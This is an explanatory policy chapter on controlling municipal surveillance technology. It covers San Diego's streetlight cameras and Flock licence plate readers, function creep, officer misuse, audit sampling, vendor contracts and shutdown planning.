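8. **Shutdown.** The supervisor switches the counters off after ten false alerts in an hour, or as soon as a steward reports a dangerous crowd in a green zone.
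9. **Notice.** Residents receive letters at least a week before the festival, and signs stand at every side road before the first camera.
10. **Contract.** The vendor may not keep the price, test results or technical design secret from the council or the privacy board. The department may not accept free equipment or extra functions.
11. **Breach.** If a device stores or sends an image, the supervisor switches off all the counters. The city seals the image for an outside investigator and deletes it when the investigation and any court case have ended.
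12. **Report.** Within 30 days, the department publishes every alert, what staff did about it, any dangerous crowd that stewards noticed first, all complaints and the full cost.
13. **Expiry.** The approval ends at midnight after the festival, and the department removes the devices within two days. The council may not vote on counters for another festival until the privacy board has discussed the report in public.

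## Controlling access, sharing and new uses after launch

The council's approval for the hypothetical festival ends at midnight, which leaves little time to find another use for the counters. A permanent camera network stays up for years while officials, software and police priorities change. San Diego has installed two such networks in ten years and shut down both.

### San Diego from 2016 to 2026

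In 2016, San Diego agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with cameras and sensors. The city's sustainability department had proposed them to tell residents about traffic and available parking spaces, according to *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune article. PANA, an immigrant and refugee group that campaigned against the cameras, republished the article.

The police took more than a year to realise that 3,000 of the streetlights had cameras. In 2018 they began using the footage, notably to investigate a fatal shooting at a fast-food restaurant. The cameras also filmed a sheriff's deputy fatally shooting a man who was running away, and prosecutors later used the footage to convict the deputy.

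In June 2020, police obtained streetlight footage of Black Lives Matter protesters. *Whose Streets?*, a report on smart-city technology, notes that the city had posted its agreement to share data with the police on its website, but residents had not expected the streetlights to film protests. The council set aside the project's funding, and the mayor ordered the cameras turned off. That November, councillors voted unanimously for a surveillance ordinance and a privacy board.

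In *From the Mayor's Desk*, Mayor Todd Gloria (2023) reminded residents that a grand jury had concluded in June 2022 that police use of the streetlight cameras raised no valid privacy concerns, and had urged San Diego to restore that use immediately. In August 2023 the council approved cameras and plate readers on 500 streetlights, according to Axios' *San Diego approves smart streetlight cameras* (2023). The city signed a five-year agreement with Ubicquia, and Flock supplied the plate readers.

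The new network launched with a wrong setting that let other California agencies search its plate data from 29 December 2023 to 17 January 2024, although the contract and the police department's own policy barred outside agencies from doing so. San Diego Police Department's *Revised Annual Report Automated License Plate Recognition (ALPR)* (2025) lists 12,914 searches, but its daily figures add up to 12,814. No more than 41 readers were working at the time, so the searches could have revealed little about most drivers. An internal audit found the error and Flock corrected it the same day, but the department left it out of its original annual report.

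The Dispute Index's *San Diego plate reader internal affairs searches and shutoff vote* (2026) lists Border Patrol and ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency, among the outside agencies that searched the plate reader data. The police say no federal agency had access during the weeks of those searches. Before May 2025, however, they deliberately shared plate data with eight federal and out-of-state agencies in cases such as human trafficking and crimes against children. They say none of those cases concerned immigration.

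#### The case for keeping the readers

The San Diego Police Department's *Annual Surveillance Report* lists more than 244,000 searches of license plate reader data in 2025. According to the department, these searches played a key role in 361 cases and supported 269 arrests. They also helped police recover 259 stolen vehicles, find four missing people and solve nine of the year's 28 homicides. For 2024, the department named four homicides that it said it could not have solved without the readers.

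These figures are the department's own, and it admits that it has few measurements from before the readers were installed. But it says it counts a case only if the readers made a significant difference. The city paid about $1.45 million in advance for 2025, or roughly $4,000 per case, and that fee also covered the video cameras. That is a reasonable price if, in even a few of those cases, a killer would have gone free without the readers. The council voted 5 to 3 in December 2025 to keep all 54 of the police department's surveillance technologies, according to the local journalist Tamrat.

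#### The internal affairs searches

The local ACLU foundation sued the city in September 2026. In October, Stephen Whitburn, a councillor who had voted for the readers several times, withdrew his support because residents feared immigration officers would use the data, according to PANA's *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026), a republished public radio report. The police denial may have been true, but residents could not check it, and the department had already omitted one sharing failure from a public report.

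On 12 November, McWhinney (2026) reported in *San Diego Police Used Flock to Surveil Officers, Domestic Violence Victim* that internal affairs investigators had the plate data searched in August 2025 for an officer's personal car and a domestic violence victim's car. The department suspected the officer of a sexual relationship with the victim, whom he had met on a police call. The searches were part of an official investigation, although some later accounts described them as misuse by a single officer. The department said that its policy allowed the searches and that it had used plate readers in six misconduct inquiries.

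Investigators had a serious reason to look into an officer who may have been exploiting a victim, and failing to investigate would also have wronged her. But she was not accused of anything, and the search of her movements did not help because the plate data never showed the two cars near each other. Location data from the officer's patrol car later placed it at her home, according to The Dispute Index. Investigators could have started with those records, which did not require tracking the woman's car.

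Four days later, the council voted 7–0, with two members absent, to end the use of plate readers. It voted 5–2 to end the use of streetlight cameras but kept dozens of other police technologies, according to PANA's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026). Gloria had said in October that limiting the readers meant "making life easier for criminals", but he promised not to veto the decision. The surveillance ordinance made it easier for the council to act because it already required a yearly review, so the council president only had to bring the date forward.

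### How new uses arrive

Function creep is the use of a system or its data for purposes beyond the approved one. It can be unplanned, and San Diego's two networks illustrate most of the ways it happens.

| Route | Example | What could block it |
|---|---|---|
| Spare capability in the hardware | The city bought cameras to measure traffic and parking, but they also filmed people | Sensors that can only count vehicles |
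| Stored footage | Detectives searched recordings from a traffic project | Deleting each image once the software has counted the vehicles |
| Software updates | An update in December 2025 changed the search system for the whole plate network | A council vote before staff switch on any new function |
| A new agency with access | Police joined the streetlight project in 2018, and other agencies searched the plate data by mistake in 2023 | Separate approval for each recipient, and a test of the settings before launch |
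| Pressure after a serious crime | A fatal shooting gave police a strong reason to use the streetlights | A written list of crimes that justify access, and an outsider who approves each request |

The San Diego update happened to improve oversight by adding a fuller audit log and a menu of offence types. But a vendor can also use an update to add a more powerful search tool, without any work on the streetlights themselves.

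Requests to use footage for a new purpose are hardest to refuse after a serious crime, because they are often justified. If a traffic camera has filmed a murderer, few officials will tell the victim's family that the footage can only be used for traffic enforcement. If the footage helps solve the case, the city also has a reason to keep more of it for future investigations. A rule that limits cameras to traffic is therefore unlikely to last if the cameras store pictures of people. Programmes can also run longer than planned, as in France, which repeatedly extended its temporary experiment.

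Some new uses do good, as the deputy's conviction shows. A council may decide that solving murders is worth the loss of privacy, but in San Diego, detectives were using the first network before residents could debate that tradeoff.

### A local camera in a national search

A city that buys licence plate readers may also be joining a national network. Each reader sends its records to the vendor's servers, and sharing settings determine who can search them. If the settings are open, an officer a thousand miles away can enter a plate number and see where the car has been in that city. Councillors who approve 50 local readers may not realise that open settings would let thousands of agencies track their residents.

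In September 2026, Flock had about 120,000 cameras across every American state except Alaska, according to *Flock, l’entreprise de surveillance au cœur des controverses aux Etats-Unis* (Chatellier, 2026), an article from the French data protection authority's research lab. About 7,000 police agencies, roughly 40 per cent of the country's total, had contracts with the company. Officers could search over 80,000 cameras through the nationwide lookup, according to *Flock, Ring and Atlanta’s network of more than 28,000 integrated cameras* (Atlanta Community Press Collective, 2026).

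The same local news organisation found that Atlanta police had at least 15 times searched thousands of cameras to track migrants, although the department had said that it gave federal agencies no help with immigration enforcement that year. Even if a town forbids such searches on its own licence plate readers, outside agencies could still get sightings from them unless the town's settings block access. After analysing millions of searches, EFF concluded that agencies elsewhere had also gone well beyond specific investigations, and blamed the lack of a warrant requirement.

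Some officers used the network for private reasons:

- San José police fired an officer who, they said, had used his personal phone to look up plate data and pass it to a cousin suspected of domestic violence, according to ABC7's *San Jose police officer fired for allegedly sharing Flock camera data* (2026).
- Prosecutors charged a former Milwaukee officer with tracking someone he was dating and that person's ex.
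- Police in Florida arrested a deputy who had allegedly searched 300 times for a woman he wanted to date. Reporters had noticed the pattern in the department's audit data, according to the Institute for Justice (2026), a civil liberties law firm that keeps a list of such cases.

Flock's main response has been better auditing. Augusta CEO's *Flock Safety Introduces Audit Assistance* (2026) carries the company's announcement of a tool that flags searches unlike an agency's usual ones. Flock said it had always kept a record of every search, but conceded that checking those records had been "manual, tedious, and reactive". In Georgia, audits that used the tool led to internal investigations and some criminal charges, according to AJC's *Tool for tracking Flock camera access leads to more police abuse allegations* (2026). But Flock launched the tool only in April 2026, after selling to police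 for about six years. CBS News reported that a Georgia sheriff who dismissed deputies after an audit said the company had "failed from the beginning" to build in safeguards.

Mountain View, California, also switched off its readers on 2 February 2026 and ended its contract three weeks later. The Los Angeles police let their Flock contract expire after an audit found that in two months they had wrongly investigated 161 people whose cars the readers had flagged as stolen, according to 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People*. Culver City, also in California, kept its readers but restricted how police may use and share the data. Many more places have recently taken this approach, according to the Policing Project.

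### Limits on storage, access and sharing

Short retention is the most dependable of these controls, because nobody can search data that no longer exists. San Diego kept plate sightings for 30 days and video for 13. But 30 days is long enough to reveal someone's routine, and the internal affairs searches took place despite that limit. A storage limit also has no effect on live alerts, which go out as soon as a listed car passes. It doesn't cover copies that an officer has downloaded or an outside agency has saved, so a city should set a time limit for those too, with an exception for evidence in an open case.

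Named accounts let a department find out who ran a search, but they do less to prevent misuse when many people have them. In San Diego, 1,146 people could use the plate system, and Atlanta gave access to every officer. The head of Atlanta's police union defended this, saying patrol officers sometimes need to find a car quickly. A city could meet that need by letting every officer receive alerts about wanted cars while allowing only a small team to look up past movements.

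Officers should also have to record a reason for each search. The Austin Chronicle's *Emails reveal improper use by APD of license plate reader program* reports that during Austin's trial of plate readers, one search in five at times had no clearly documented reason. San Diego began requiring a case or incident number in January 2024, and the share of searches without the required details fell below 1 per cent, though with 140,000 searches that year, that could still be more than a thousand. A case or incident number is also weak evidence of a proper reason if the officer chooses it. An officer tracking a former partner could enter the number of a real burglary, and only a reviewer who opened the burglary file would notice that the car was unrelated.

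Loosely worded policies can permit new uses. San Diego's policy allowed "official law enforcement purposes" and gave examples, such as finding vehicles connected to investigations. The department could argue that a staff misconduct inquiry qualified. A closed list of purposes would have required the department to ask the council first.

Limits on sharing fail in two main ways. One is a wrong setting, as in San Diego's first weeks. The city could have caught it before launch by asking a neighbouring police force to try a search. The other is an officer running a search as a favour. After San Diego's police banned sharing with other states in May 2025, one officer still gave plate data to an Arizona agency for a domestic violence case. The department flagged the search at once and retrained him, so the control partly worked, but the agency already had the data. No local rule can override a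 valid court order, which is another reason to store less data.

### What an audit of searches can find

In September 2026, Atlanta published an audit of its police officers' plate searches. Reviewers had flagged 0.07 per cent of 115,578 searches, or roughly 79, for further investigation (Abusaid, 2026, *Flock audit finds dozens of questionable searches by Atlanta police officers*). In mid-November, the police expected the investigation to take up to 60 more days (95.5 WSB, 2026, *Atlanta police audit finds majority of Flock searches complied with policy*). By then, they had revised their policy and set up monthly audits.

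Atlanta's 79 flagged searches are not confirmed violations, and the true number could be anywhere from none to all of them. When police in McDonough, another Georgia city, reviewed 32 flagged searches, they decided that all were proper.

The figure also gives little information about the 115,499 searches that nobody flagged. If one in every 1,000 of those was improper, Atlanta would have about 115 further violations, more than the total number of flags. A filter for unusual patterns will probably catch an officer who searches for one woman 300 times, but it can easily miss one who looks up his neighbour once and enters a plausible case number. The true rate of misuse could therefore be higher or lower than 0.07 per cent.

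San Diego's weekly audits found four suspected violations among more than 244,000 searches in 2025, a rate about 40 times lower than Atlanta's. The audits mainly checked whether each search had a valid case number, so the lower rate does not show that San Diego's officers behaved better. None of the four was an internal affairs search, although searches of that kind helped to end the programme.

To estimate misuse among ordinary searches, a city has to check some at random. If a share *p* of all searches is improper and reviewers check *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one improper search is:

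1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

The formula is correct only if reviewers recognise every improper search they see. If they recognise only half, the effective value of *p* halves. The table shows both cases when one search in 1,000 is improper.

| Searches checked | Chance of finding at least one, if reviewers recognise all misuse | If they recognise half |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4% | 2% |
| 100 | 10% | 5% |
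| 1,000 | 63% | 39% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 78% |
| 6,000 | Over 99% | 95% |

San Diego's police also subscribe to Vigilant, a nationwide database of vehicle sightings from other police agencies and towing companies. The department's internal audit unit checked 40 uses of it for the 2025 report and found nothing wrong. If one use in 1,000 were improper, a random check of 40 would find no misuse about 96% of the time.

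Even if a check of 3,000 searches found none that were improper, the true rate could still be about one in 1,000, or some 240 improper searches a year at San Diego's 2025 volume. If each search takes five minutes to check, 3,000 would take 250 hours, or about six weeks of one person's work. A city that pays more than $1 million a year for its cameras can afford that.

A city needs both filters and random checks in its audits, because filters find repeated misuse with little effort and random checks can catch what they miss. The reviewers should work outside the police department and read the case files. An internal reviewer who thinks the policy allows misconduct inquiries would have approved the search of the woman's car. State law may not require any of this. Georgia punishes misuse of plate data but does not require departments to audit their searches, according to AJC's *Amid growing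 scrutiny Atlanta police look to root out Flock camera misuse* (2026).

### Contract terms

A contract should state that the city owns the images, the plate sightings and the search logs. Ownership alone is weak protection if another clause lets the vendor copy or share the data, so the contract should also forbid the vendor from selling the data, training software on them or giving them to anyone else without the city's written permission. Austin's city auditor recommended changes to the city's Flock contract to prevent unauthorised sharing. If a court orders a vendor to hand over data, the vendor should tell the city first, unless the order forbids it.

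New features should be switched off by default, and the vendor should describe each one in writing before an update. Staff can then compare the functions and sharing settings before and after the update, and repeat the test search from a neighbouring force. These terms fail if nobody checks, or if the main contractor passes the work to a company that never agreed to them. San Diego's contract was with Ubicquia, so the city had to make sure its rules also bound Flock.

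A contract that bans outside access should also penalize the vendor for violations. The vendor could lose a month's fee for each day that a forbidden agency can search the data, and after a second violation the city could end the contract without paying a penalty. Paying a full year in advance, as San Diego did, leaves the city less money to withhold, so the city should avoid it.

### Switching a network off

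San Diego's mayor ordered the city's first camera network turned off in 2020, but the cameras stayed on because of how they drew power. The city said only that it could no longer reach the data. When a second network replaced some of the old cameras more than three years later, the replaced units were to go into city storage under the contract.

The second shutdown went better. By noon on the day after the vote, every officer had lost access except two administrators who were winding the system down. Police kept what they had saved as evidence, and the city began working with Flock to erase the rest. Flock confirmed on 20 November that it had "deactivated and disconnected" its services. Ubicquia agreed to remove the cameras at no cost to the city. The deadline is 1 February 2027, according to Ludy (2026) in *San Diego begins process to remove Flock license plate cameras*.

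A vendor may still hold data after a city disconnects its service. To check, an outside engineer could note 50 sightings from different days and cameras before the deletion, then ask the vendor to search for them afterwards in both the live system and the backups. Finding nothing would be better evidence of deletion than a letter from the vendor, though a copy could still exist elsewhere. Without a deadline for this check, the question can stay unresolved, as in Trento, where councillors were still asking about deletion almost two years after the regulator had ordered it.

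San Diego should keep the search logs after it deletes the sightings. The logs show who looked up which car and why, and investigators will need them if misuse comes to light after the cameras have gone. One of the city's councillors had demanded an audit of past police use, which would be impossible without the logs. The city should move them to an office outside the police and restrict access, since they also contain plate numbers.

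A shutdown plan written before launch would cover the following:

1. Who can order the shutdown, and how quickly every user loses access.
2. How staff cut power to the cameras without turning off the streetlights.
3. Which data the city keeps as evidence, and who checks that the vendor has erased the rest.
4. Who removes the equipment, by what date and at whose expense.
5. Whether police can buy similar data elsewhere. A department that loses its own readers may still be able to search a commercial database such as Vigilant, which needs no city cameras.

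At the invented festival, most of this work takes an afternoon because the counters store no images. Suppose someone is stabbed near Gate 4, and the next morning a councillor proposes recording cameras for the following year's festival. The proposal is reasonable, but the city should assess it from scratch instead of approving the cameras as an upgrade to the counters.
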